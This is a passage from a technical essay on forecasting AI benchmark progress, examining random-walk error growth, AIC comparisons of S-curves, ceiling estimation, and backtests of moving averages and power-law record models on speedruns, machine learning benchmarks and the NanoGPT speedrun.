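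Assuming a constant mean is also generous, since improvements tend to shrink. An analyst can allow for this by fitting a straight-line trend to the log sizes. With s again at 1, this raises the factor for thirteen improvements from about 10 to 13. With three improvements, it raises the factor from 144 to about 12 billion, because the line leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. An analyst can therefore roughly estimate how fast progress is slowing from thirteen improvements, but not from three.

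### Forecasting several steps ahead

Errors grow further when a forecast covers several steps. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how quickly this happens for the costs of technologies. They modelled the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and the shocks are random with standard deviation K. A shock in one year carries over into every later year, unlike in a model where costs scatter around a fixed line and a bad year doesn't affect later ones.

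A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m changes. This average is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values between them don't affect it. On the invented benchmark, the average improvement is (67 − 40)/4 = 6.75 points whatever the three middle scores are. A poor first result, perhaps from a team that hardly tuned its model, therefore inflates the estimated rate of progress.

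For a forecast τ steps ahead, the expected squared error is

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats at every step. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the history length m. At longer horizons, the drift error contributes more than the future shocks.

A forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes. The expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m−1)/(m−3) when measured against the estimated K². The table gives the square root of this expected squared error, which is a typical error in units of the estimated K.

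| Steps ahead | Five past changes | Thirteen past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.6 |

With three past changes, the denominator is zero, so the expected squared error is infinite. Rare, enormous misses make the average squared error meaningless, but a 95% interval still exists. For one step ahead, it still extends t·s·√(1 + 1/n) on either side of the forecast.

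### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past costs. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, many industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 points. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

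The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to positive autocorrelation, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another good one. With an autocorrelation parameter of 0.63, the model matched the errors well at nearly all horizons.

They chose that parameter to match the errors, though, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. When they averaged estimates from the individual technologies, they got only 0.25, and their tests rejected this value. No single series was long enough to give a reliable estimate, so they used one value for all 53. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast past about eleven years.

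When Farmer and Lafond increased the number of past changes from 4 to 16, forecast errors fell at about the rate expected if the drift stayed constant. Old data were therefore still useful, which supports averaging over a long period when the series is long enough.

Their forecast for solar module prices is more certain because it draws on a long history. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year over 33 yearly changes, and the model gave about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at or above its 2013 level. With the same average fall and volatility but only five yearly changes, their approximate formula would put that chance at nearly 20%.

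Benchmarks don't meet all of these conditions. A cost can keep halving, but a percentage score can't rise above 100%. Unlike costs, which can move in either direction, record scores can't fall, so the shocks to a series of records can't be normally distributed.

Farmer and Lafond had one value per year, but benchmark results arrive irregularly. A forecaster can still estimate the average rate of change by dividing the total change by the time elapsed. If scores follow a random walk, though, extra results between the first and last dates don't improve that estimate. The earlier calculation, in which 48 results in one year gave half the uncertainty of 12, assumed that scores scatter around a fixed line. If shocks accumulate instead, halving the uncertainty takes a history four times as long.

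The choice of technologies also made the test somewhat easier. Farmer and Lafond selected those with falling costs by looking at each complete series, including the years they then forecast. Someone forecasting a new benchmark doesn't know whether progress on it will continue. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster progress had more volatile progress. If benchmarks follow the same pattern, the fast-moving ones that attract the most interest will be the hardest to forecast.

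### Three curves and seven to ten points

An analyst can also fit a curve to the whole history instead of averaging improvements. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this for five well-known benchmarks, fitting a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the Gompertz, to the highest score to date at each point. Both S-curves rise slowly, speed up and then level off at a ceiling, but the Gompertz starts to slow earlier and approaches its ceiling more gradually.

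Krakauer compared the curves with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. A curve with more adjustable numbers will usually fit past data better, even when the extra flexibility only follows noise, and AIC adds a penalty for it. For curves fitted by least squares with normal errors, it is, apart from a constant,

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2k

RSS is the sum of the squared errors, n is the number of points, and k is the number of quantities estimated from them. A lower score is better. If two curves' scores differ by Δ, the better curve has e^(Δ/2) times as much support as the other, which is about 1.6 times for a difference of 1 and about 150 times for a difference of 10.

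Krakauer's values are as follows.

| Benchmark | Points | Logistic | Gompertz | Line | Lowest AIC | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic | 94% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Line | |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Line | |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz | 104% |
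| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic | 92% |

The two S-curves never differ by more than 1.3 units, so the evidence favours one over the other by less than 2 to 1. On GPQA Diamond, they differ by 0.1, which makes them almost equally well supported. On MMLU, even the evidence for choosing between an S-curve and a line is weak, at 1.7 to 1. The clearest result in favour of an S-curve is on GPQA Diamond, where the logistic is 12.9 units better than the line, or more than 600 to 1.

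But AIC is unreliable when the number of points is not much larger than k. The standard correction for small samples adds

2k(k+1)/(n−k−1)

Krakauer's S-curves have four parameters and his line has two. Statisticians normally count the variance of the errors as one more, which makes five for an S-curve and three for the line. With seven points on MMLU, the small-sample correction in AICc adds 60 units to the S-curve's score and 8 to the line's.

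Krakauer does not report this calculation. If his AIC values are uncorrected, correcting them would raise the logistic's on MMLU to 85.9 and the line's to 35.0, making the line the better choice by a wide margin. The same would happen on HumanEval and even on GPQA Diamond, where the logistic would have 46.7 and the line 35.6. The line would then have the lowest value on all five benchmarks.

The size of the correction depends on how an analyst counts parameters. If the analyst doesn't count the error variance, the line still does better on MMLU, by 30.0 to 45.9, but the logistic remains 2 units better on GPQA Diamond. Statisticians derived the correction for linear regression, so it is only a rough guide for S-curves.

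It's also not certain that the published values are uncorrected. Krakauer calls them AIC without giving a formula, and the values for MATH are puzzling. A logistic curve with very distant upper and lower limits can be almost straight, so the best-fitting one should fit at least as well as a line. Because it has two extra parameters, its ordinary AIC should be at most 4 units worse than the line's, but on MATH it is 7.5 units worse. Krakauer may have restricted the range of the curves, his fitting program may have missed the best fit, or he may have used another version of the formula. The reversal on MMLU therefore holds only if the published values are uncorrected.

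A lower AIC for the line wouldn't mean that progress will continue in a straight line. Krakauer estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 percentage points a year across all models in his data, which would take a benchmark from 0% to 100% in three years. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a line is clearly wrong in the long run, but seven or eight data points may be too few to show which S-curve should replace it.

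The formula also assumes that the errors at different points are independent, which is doubtful for a series of running maximums. A lucky high score stays in the record until a later model beats it, and any weaker results in between disappear. The fitted ceilings need similar caution, because HumanEval's 104% is impossible and Krakauer's table gives no margin of error for the other two. He calls conclusions from so little data provisional, and the curves are only a preliminary to his main analysis of how scores on different benchmarks move together.

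### Estimating a ceiling from early results

The ceiling is often what forecasters most want from an S-curve, and early results are a poor guide to it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why with the equation for logistic growth. If y is the current level, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling, the speed of growth is

k·(1 − y/L)·y

While y is far below the ceiling L, the ceiling has almost no effect on growth. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than it would be without one, a difference that ordinary noise can easily hide. Early data can therefore give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate but not of the ceiling. After the midpoint, new data help to estimate the ceiling but add little information about the initial growth rate.

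Even after growth starts to slow, the estimated ceiling depends on the choice of curve. A simple logistic grows fastest at half its ceiling, and a Gompertz curve at about 37% of its ceiling. Suppose that progress on a benchmark was fastest at a score of 40%. The logistic then puts the ceiling at 80%, while the Gompertz curve puts it at 109%, which is above the maximum possible score, so no ceiling would be visible. If the two curves are as hard to tell apart as Krakauer's, the analyst's preference decides between these very different estimates.

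Even perfect data may not show where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then start to slow. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.25, so even infinitely many error-free measurements up to that point couldn't show which curve was the right one.

Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation 500 times, each time with five data points. The points came from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, before its midpoint, with random noise of 0.05 added. The first three true values were all below 0.05, so noise could easily exceed them. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied its true value.

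The average estimate from five points looks surprisingly accurate partly because of the method's starting assumption. Before seeing any data, the method treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The average of that range is 1, which was also the true ceiling, so an analyst with no data would have estimated it exactly. The averages also don't show how much single estimates vary, and Sandberg and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in any one trial is far larger.

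Knowing the growth rate may have helped less than the averages suggest. The reported standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19 when the rate was supplied. If those figures describe the spread of the 500 estimates, the typical miss was about 0.18 with an unknown rate and 0.19 with a known one, so knowing the rate removed most of the bias but didn't make the typical estimate more accurate.

Real forecasts from S-curves have tended to predict limits that are too early or too low. According to Sandberg and colleagues, they usually put the start of the slowdown close to the present, and their early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. One paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. The count had reached at least ten times that number by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. Forecasters also repeatedly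 predicted an imminent peak in world oil production while production kept rising.

For this reason, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth starts to slow very early. If the best score so far on a benchmark is 30%, a fitted ceiling near 60% may reflect the fitting method more than the limits of AI.

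### What outside knowledge adds

Forecasters, though, usually have more to go on than the series. Sandberg and colleagues recommend using as much knowledge of the subject as possible. Forecasters know that a percentage score can't pass 100%, they may have a theory of why progress slows, and they have seen many other benchmarks. Such knowledge can narrow a forecast a great deal, but any error in it will affect the forecast too.

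In the simplest case, an analyst fixes the ceiling by assuming that a score follows a logistic curve from 0% to 100%. The score's log-odds then follow a straight line, so the analyst has to estimate only two numbers instead of four.

Suppose a benchmark's record was 40% a year ago and is 67% today. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% passes through both points and predicts 86% next year and 95% the year after. If faulty tests lower the real ceiling to 84%, roughly where the audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests it might be, a logistic curve through the same two points predicts 79% and 83%. Both curves fit the history, so the forecasts differ by 7 and then 12 points only because of the assumed ceiling.

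Assuming a particular curve can make a forecast look more certain than the data justify. Three exact measurements are enough to determine every parameter of a simple logistic, including its ceiling. But if the early results contain no information about the ceiling, the estimate comes entirely from the choice of a logistic. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". They also cite a 1998 study in which Meade and Islam simulated data from known curves and found that a good fit was an inadequate guide to which curve had produced the data.

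Other benchmarks can supply much more information than a few results on one benchmark. Erdil and Sevilla used a random effects model, which gives each benchmark its own typical improvement size but assumes that these sizes come from a common distribution. In their fit to 254 benchmarks, the typical log size had a variance of about 0.2 across benchmarks, while the log sizes of improvements within each benchmark had a variance of a little over 1. Typical improvement sizes therefore differed much less between benchmarks than successive improvements did on the same benchmark.

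The table shows how much this could help someone forecast the next improvement. The middle column uses the earlier interval with the scatter, s, set to 1. The last column uses the same scatter but takes the average trend and the variance between benchmarks from the pooled data, as if both were known exactly.

| Past improvements on the benchmark | 95% factor from its own history | 95% factor with pooled data |
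|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8.6 |
| 3 | 144 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 14 | 7.7 |
| 13 | 9.6 | 7.5 |

On these assumptions, a forecaster with pooled data from other benchmarks but no results from the new one could give a narrower range than a forecaster with thirteen improvements on the new benchmark and no knowledge of others. The new benchmark's own history adds little because the pooled data already supply most of what it could show. That history has 38% of the weight in the estimate of the benchmark's typical improvement after three improvements, and 73% after thirteen.

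Pooling makes forecasts less accurate for unusual benchmarks. Suppose the improvements on a new benchmark are typically five times as large as the pooled trend predicts. After three of them, the model's estimate will have moved only 38% of the way from the pooled size to the true size on a logarithmic scale. It will be about 1.8 times the pooled size, which is still too small by a factor of almost 3. The narrow interval is right only if the new benchmark resembles the older ones in Erdil and Sevilla's data, which ended in November 2021.

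Theory can also predict a pattern that pooled data don't show. Erdil and Sevilla suspected that most benchmarks have some errors that no model can remove, so progress should eventually slow as scores approach that limit, but they saw no sign of a slowdown in their data. A forecaster who includes one therefore has to choose where it starts without evidence from these records.

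## Backtests of moving averages and record models

In theory, pooling gives a forecaster a usable range even for a benchmark with no history of its own. Erdil and Sevilla tested the idea on real records. They also tested a moving average, but only on video games, where they had enough data.

### Why video games

Machine learning benchmarks are awkward to study together because they use many different metrics. In speedrunning, every record is a time, and players keep beating each other's times for years. Speedrun.com publishes the results, which Erdil and Sevilla consider quite reliable from about 2010 onwards.

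In an earlier attempt, *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, Sevilla (2021) collected 1,462 runs in 22 categories from 15 games, where a category is a game together with a set of rules for finishing it. He extrapolated the records by date and couldn't beat a no-change forecast. In a comment under the post, he reported that he did beat it once he arranged the records by number (first, second, third). He reasoned that progress depends on how many attempts players make, and that the number of records tracks this better than the date does.

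For the 2023 paper, Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on the site and kept every category with at least 50 records by October 2022, which left 25 categories and 1,731 records. A wider set of 53 categories gave much the same results. Both sets contain only games in which progress continued for at least 50 records, and a forecaster looking at the first ten records could not have known that it would.

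### Improvements that shrink with each record

Let R(t) be the t-th record time in a category. The size of the next improvement is log(R(t)/R(t+1)), which for small improvements is nearly the same as the percentage cut. The model is a straight line for the logarithm of that size:

log log(R(t)/R(t+1)) = α + β·log t + error

Undoing the outer logarithm gives a typical improvement of e^α·t^β, which is a power law in the record number. If β is −1, the tenth improvement is typically a tenth the size of the first. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the first ten records of every category and found an average α of −2.03 and an average β of −1.30. A typical first improvement therefore cuts the record by about 12%, and a typical tenth by about 0.7%.

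Each category has its own α and β. A fixed effects model fits each category separately. Three records give only two improvements, so the line goes exactly through both, however unusual they are. In the random effects model, the α's and β's of all the categories come from shared normal distributions, whose means and variances the model estimates from all the data.

Even the pooled estimate changed a good deal with more data, with the average β rising to −0.93 when the model was fitted to the first 50 records instead of the first ten. Record times level off above zero only if β is below −1, because improvements then shrink fast enough. Ignoring random scatter, the ten-record fit has a typical game levelling off at about 64% of its first record time, while the 50-record fit has no such floor. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that β is too close to −1 to say which is right.

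The model also leaves out trend breaks, in which slow progress suddenly gives way to a lasting period of faster progress. Only a few of the 25 series showed one, and none seemed to show two. Erdil and Sevilla tried hidden Markov models, in which a series switches between unobserved states such as slow and fast progress, but these did no better than the plain regression. So even 1,731 records, far more than any machine learning benchmark has, were too few to test a model of trend breaks.

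### The moving average against no change

In the main test, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the random effects model to the first ten records in each category and used it to forecast the remaining 1,481 improvements. The exponential moving average and the fixed effects model had an advantage because each of their forecasts could use every earlier record.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Average absolute error |
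|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.332% | 0.768% |
| Exponential moving average | 3.319% | 0.678% |
| Fixed effects power law | 3.221% | 0.615% |
| Random effects power law | 3.203% | 0.591% |

(The paper calls the first measure "mean L² error". It must be a root mean square, because a plain average of squares could not be larger than the average improvement unless some improvements were enormous.)

A no-change forecast misses by the size of the improvement, so its average error in the second column, 0.768%, is also the average improvement. Its error in the first column is over four times as large because a few huge improvements dominate that measure. No method predicted those improvements, so the methods look similar in the first column. In the second, the exponential average is 12% better than no change and the random effects model is 23% better.

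To test the differences, Erdil and Sevilla drew repeated random samples from the 1,481 forecasts. The random effects model beat the no-change forecast by 0.13 percentage points. This small gap is highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻⁵) because the model was slightly better in almost every case. They don't give the exact share, and the caption of their scatter plot has the placeholder "X%" instead. The model's advantage over the exponential average was not significant (p = 0.15). They report no test of the exponential average against the no-change forecast, where the gap is only 0.013 percentage points.

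The figure of 10⁻⁵ is probably too small. Sampling forecasts one at a time treats them as independent, but they come from only 25 categories, and errors in forecasts for the same game are likely to be correlated.

### When averaging begins to pay

Erdil and Sevilla then varied the cutoff K, the number of records in each category before the forecasts begin. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percent.

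| Method | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.546 | 3.314 | 3.332 | 1.346 | 1.357 |
| Exponential moving average | 3.790 | 3.447 | 3.319 | 1.268 | 1.281 |
| Fixed effects | 3.538 | 3.173 | 3.221 | 1.225 | 1.252 |
| Random effects | 3.285 | 3.163 | 3.203 | 1.224 | 1.272 |

The exponential average performs worse than the no-change forecast at K = 3 and K = 5, about as well at K = 10, and about 6% better at K = 20 and K = 30. Pooling helps most at K = 3, where the random effects model performs much better than every other method. By K = 30, the separate power laws perform better than the random effects model.

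The columns cover different sets of forecasts, so errors along a row are not directly comparable. The K = 3 column covers 1,656 forecasts, and the K = 30 column covers only 981 of those. Every method's error more than halves between K = 10 and K = 20 because some of the largest improvements came between the tenth and twentieth records and are excluded at K = 20.

The stages can be separated because the columns overlap. The exponential average always uses the whole history up to each record, so for this method the columns differ mainly in which forecasts they count. Subtracting one column's total squared error from the previous column's gives the error for the forecasts in between.

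| Records already set | Forecasts | No change | Exponential moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 50 | 8.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 to 9 | 125 | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 10 to 19 | 250 | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| 20 to 29 | 250 | 1.30% | 1.22% |
| 30 or more | 981 | 1.36% | 1.28% |

With five to nine records, the moving average's error was about 50% larger than that of a forecast of no change. The moving average became more accurate only after about twenty records. These numbers are approximate because the best smoothing weight may have differed from column to column.

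Another problem is that Erdil and Sevilla chose that weight with hindsight. One number shared by all 25 categories can't overfit 1,481 forecasts very much, but the small wins at K = 20 and K = 30 somewhat overstate how well the average forecasts. The losses at K = 3 and K = 5 are stronger evidence against the average, because it lost there even with the benefit of hindsight.

### Records eight weeks ahead

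All of these forecasts concern the next record, whenever it comes. Erdil and Sevilla also forecast the record on a fixed date, eight weeks ahead, which requires a model of timing. They fitted the logarithm of the gap between records to a straight line in the record number. If the gaps were lengthening, they drew future gaps from that line. Otherwise they drew at random from the past gaps, so that the model would not predict records coming faster and faster without limit. They combined the simulated gaps with the fixed effects power law for sizes, starting after each of the 15th to 45th records in every category.

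The error was 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change (p < 10⁻⁶). This test is more informative than the earlier ones because no change is a much stronger baseline for forecasts at a fixed date than for forecasts of the next record.

The comparison still favours the model a little, because every eight-week window opens with a new record and records may come in bursts. A test that started on random dates would fall more often into the long quiet spells, where a forecast of no change does well. Erdil and Sevilla also didn't include a moving average in this test. The model needs about 15 records from the same category before it can start, one more than the longest history in their machine learning data.

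In both speedrunning and machine learning, the gaps between records stay about constant or lengthen slowly. They would lengthen much faster under a model that predicts their growth without any data, by treating every attempt as a random draw from a fixed distribution and a record as any draw that beats all the earlier ones. If 10% of draws would beat the current record, the next record takes about ten attempts. On average, 5% of draws would beat that one, so the one after takes about twenty. Erdil and Sevilla prove that in the long run the gaps grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, with each record. At a steady rate of attempts, a gap of one day would grow to sixty years in ten records. The model could match the actual gaps if the number of attempts grew exponentially, but Erdil and Sevilla object that with enough freedom to vary both the distribution and the rate of attempts, it can fit any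 series.

### The test on machine learning benchmarks

The machine learning data end in November 2021 and come from Papers With Code, which is missing many results. Erdil and Sevilla used metrics that run from 0% to 100%, such as accuracy, and counted 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements.

The paper's rule for including benchmarks is unclear. The stated minimum is eight records, which means seven improvements, but 435 such benchmarks would have at least 3,045 improvements, almost twice the reported total. "Records" here may mean results of any kind. The fit required only four records per benchmark and excluded the last improvement on each, which left 967 improvements on 254 benchmarks. That is an average of 3.8 per benchmark, and some had just two.

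The model is the same as before, except that it measures improvements in log-odds. If L(t) is the log-odds of the error rate at the t-th record, then

log(L(t) − L(t+1)) = α + β·log t + error

The average α was −1.545 and β was −0.573. Each benchmark could have its own α, but β was the same for all benchmarks, because the estimated differences in β were practically zero and allowing for them didn't improve the forecasts.

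The invented benchmark from the start had records of 40, 52, 60, 65 and 67 percent. For a fifth improvement, the pooled trend alone predicts a gain of 0.085 in log-odds, which would bring the score to 68.8%. The four improvements so far were typically about 1.7 times what the trend predicts. The model gives the benchmark's own history 41% of the weight, on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies the predicted gain by 1.25, which raises the forecast to 69.3%. The moving averages predicted about 72%.

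Erdil and Sevilla tested the model on the 254 improvements they had left out. They also tried a version with exponential decay, which replaces log t with t.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Random effects, exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Random effects, power law | 16.93% | 10.61% |

The power law beats the no-change forecast by 30% on the first measure (p < 10⁻⁵). Its lead over exponential decay is tiny, and the paper is inconsistent about it, saying in one sentence that the comparison is too noisy to show which model is better and in the next that the small differences are statistically significant.

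Short histories make it hard to distinguish a power law from exponential decay. Under the fitted power law, the second improvement is 67% of the size of the first, while the tenth is 94% of the size of the ninth. Exponential decay would keep that fraction constant, so the two patterns differ greatly over ten improvements but only slightly over three or four. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that benchmarks show diminishing returns but that their data can't establish what form these take, and Epoch AI describes the result the same way.

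The paper also considers why a power law might not carry over from games to benchmarks. A popular game may at first attract far more effort than its difficulty calls for, which the paper calls a "resource overhang". Early records would then fall quickly until the overhang is used up, after which improvements might shrink exponentially. A standard equation from the economics of research produces this pattern, but it fitted the speedrunning data poorly.

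### What it takes to beat "no improvement"

The survey *Forecasting* recommends comparing any new method with many suitable existing ones and testing whether the differences are significant. The machine learning test has only one outside comparison, the no-change forecast, which is always wrong about the next record. Beating it shows some skill at predicting the size of an improvement, but is not evidence of skill at predicting when the improvement will happen.

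How much skill can be worked out from the published errors. Consider an even simpler rule than a moving average, which predicts the same improvement for every benchmark. Since a no-change forecast misses by exactly the size of the improvement, the 254 improvements had a mean of 16.9% and a root mean square of 24.04%. A constant forecast of 16.9% would therefore have had an error of

√(24.04² − 16.9²) = 17.1%

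This is slightly better than the exponential decay model and slightly worse than the power law. A rule that uses no information about the individual benchmark can get nearly all of the 30% gain over a no-change forecast.

The constant benefits from hindsight because it is the mean of the improvements it forecasts. A real forecaster would have to use earlier improvements, which tend to be larger. But a constant that was ten points too high would still have an error of 19.8%, far below 24.04%. The power law may have a clearer advantage in average absolute error, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate that error for a constant.

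The same arithmetic for video games gives 3.24%. A single constant chosen with hindsight would therefore have beaten the exponential average, which scored 3.319%, but not the random effects model. The most important comparison to add to the machine learning test is therefore a pooled average of past improvements, which doesn't require a long history from any one benchmark.

An exponential average might also do better on benchmarks than it did on games. The tenth improvement is typically 5% as large as the first in the games, but 27% as large on the benchmarks. An average lags less when improvements shrink slowly, so it might start to beat the no-change baseline well before twenty records. Few benchmarks get past ten records, so this would be hard to test on individual benchmarks, but a test pooled over all 254 was already possible with the 2021 data.

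### Were benchmarks far from saturation?

Erdil and Sevilla concluded from the model that large sudden improvements in AI are rare but can't be ruled out. About 2% of the model's errors exceeded a factor of 7.4, as a normal distribution predicts. They round this to say that about one improvement in fifty will be ten times the recent size, though the fitted scatter implies that a factor of ten would occur closer to once in sixty.

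The other conclusion was that benchmarks were far from saturation. With β at about −0.5, improvements in log-odds add up without limit, so the fitted error rates approach zero rather than levelling off above it.

This prediction has held up reasonably well as a statement about how much room was left, since scores went on rising, but it would have been a poor guide to how long benchmarks would last. By 2026, Akhtar and colleagues put 29 of their 60 widely used benchmarks above their saturation threshold. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) classes SWE-bench as saturating and predicts the same for IFEval, where scores were already between 87% and 94%. These findings don't conflict with the model, because it counts record-setting improvements, not years, and a benchmark can be many improvements away from its limit and still reach it in eighteen months. Also, most of the benchmarks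 that had saturated by 2026 were not in the 2021 data.

The evidence against a slowdown is also weaker than it looks. A regression on the sizes of records can show improvements getting smaller, but it cannot show that progress has stopped completely, because a benchmark with no new records adds no data to it.

Improvements on FrontierMath Tier 4 were much larger than those in the pooled trend, so a forecaster using that trend would have expected a far slower climb. The best score rose from about 5% to 97.6%, or 6.6 units of log-odds. Ten typical improvements in the 2021 fit add up to about 1 unit, or nearly 2 on average when allowing for occasional big jumps. Even on the original problems alone, the rise to 38% was 2.5 units.

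### A machine learning series with 77 records

At least one machine learning record now has a history as long as those of the video games. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

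METR wanted to compare the contributions of people and AI agents, and didn't test any forecasts. The figures still show the familiar pattern of shrinking improvements. The first 20 records brought the time down to about 3 minutes by January 2025, with an average cut of about 13% each. The next 57 averaged 1.3%. The average cut fell by a factor of about 11, while the power law from the fifty-record fit to video games would give a factor between 6 and 7.

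Early progress was fast partly because it was catching up with published research. By METR's classification, most of the first 20 records applied techniques that had already been published, while a third of the later ones introduced new ideas. This looks much like a resource overhang, although that explanation fit the games poorly.

The dates of new records are less regular than the sizes of the improvements. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds within three months. A no-change forecast made in January would have looked accurate for half a year. An average of past improvements cannot predict either the pause or its end.

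A series of 77 records is long enough to backtest a moving average on dozens of forecasts. However, it is only one series, and training times have no equivalent of the 100% ceiling that cuts most benchmark histories short.

### Long series from dated questions

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, obtained long series differently. They used dated test questions, such as questions about news articles or patents from a given year, and scored the same model on the questions from each period. A model released in 2024 can thus have one score for 2007, another for 2008, and so on.

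The backtests covered 12 datasets, some with questions spanning almost twenty years, and 19 open-source models, six of which were others on the list with a "thinking" mode switched on. Each method forecast a model's score in the next year or month from its scores in earlier years or months. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points.

| Method | Yearly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
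| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| No change | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

The no-change forecast had about a third less error than the historical mean in the yearly tests and about a fifth less in the monthly tests. Simple exponential smoothing, which is an exponential moving average of the scores themselves, was slightly worse than no change in the yearly tests and 21% better in the monthly tests. Chronos-2, a forecasting model trained on many other time series, did best in both.

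Random error probably explains why smoothing helped only with the monthly scores. Several of the datasets have 10,000 questions a year, or about 830 a month. For a score near 50%, the random error is 0.5 points in a yearly score and 1.7 in a monthly one. A no-change forecast repeats all of the latest month's error, while averaging over several months cancels some of it. Yearly scores have little random error to remove, so including older values mostly makes the forecast out of date.

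Thomas and colleagues found a different ranking of methods on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its maintainers keep extending. The monthly error was 8.5 points for the no-change forecast and 9.1 for exponential smoothing, compared with 15.5 for the historical mean. None of the more elaborate methods beat the no-change forecast. The data cover only two years, and each forecast needed a year of history, so this result comes from about a dozen months of forecasts.

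A smaller forecast error also didn't always lead to better decisions. When Thomas and colleagues used the monthly forecasts to pick the best model for the following month, the no-change forecast did worse than the historical mean. Much of its advantage in forecast error came from errors that all the models shared, for instance in a month with unusually hard questions. These shared errors don't affect which model comes first, and without them, the no-change forecast's advantage over the historical mean shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%.

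These results come from testing a fixed model on changing questions, whereas a benchmark record follows successive models on the same questions. Unlike records, the scores in this test can fall as easily as they rise, and each series has a value for nearly every period. The test is good evidence that averaging helps when random error is large compared with real change, but it does not estimate how well an average would forecast progress from one model to the next.

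The latest value was also hard to beat in forecasts of single training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models and other forecasters predicted how a training run's results would develop, and none improved on the last value across all the data sources. The language models were too optimistic where the curve had stopped rising. Given only the curve so far, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a further gain of more than 1% in 81% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85%, compared with 25% for LC-PFN, which is not a language model.

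## Longer series built by combining many tests

Few individual benchmarks will produce enough records for a moving average, so researchers have built longer series by combining many tests. Epoch AI puts dozens of benchmarks on one scale, so the series can continue with harder new tests once older ones are saturated. METR collects tasks that take people from seconds to many hours and estimates how long a task each model can complete.

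### Linking an old benchmark to a new one

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out Epoch AI's method. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a low slope, because scores on it rise gradually as models improve.

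Suppose models X and Y have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, while a later model, Z, has taken only the new one.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 2% | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Z | not tested | 73% | 5.1 |

Only differences in capability matter, so the analyst can choose the zero and the unit by giving the old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's capability is then the log-odds of its score on the old benchmark, which is 0 for X and 2.0 for Y. On the new benchmark, X's log-odds are −3.9 and Y's are −2.0. Two units of capability therefore raise the log-odds by 1.9, which gives a slope of about 0.95. The new benchmark's difficulty is 4.1, the capability a model would need to score 50% on it. Z's score of 73% puts its capability about one unit higher, at 5.1.

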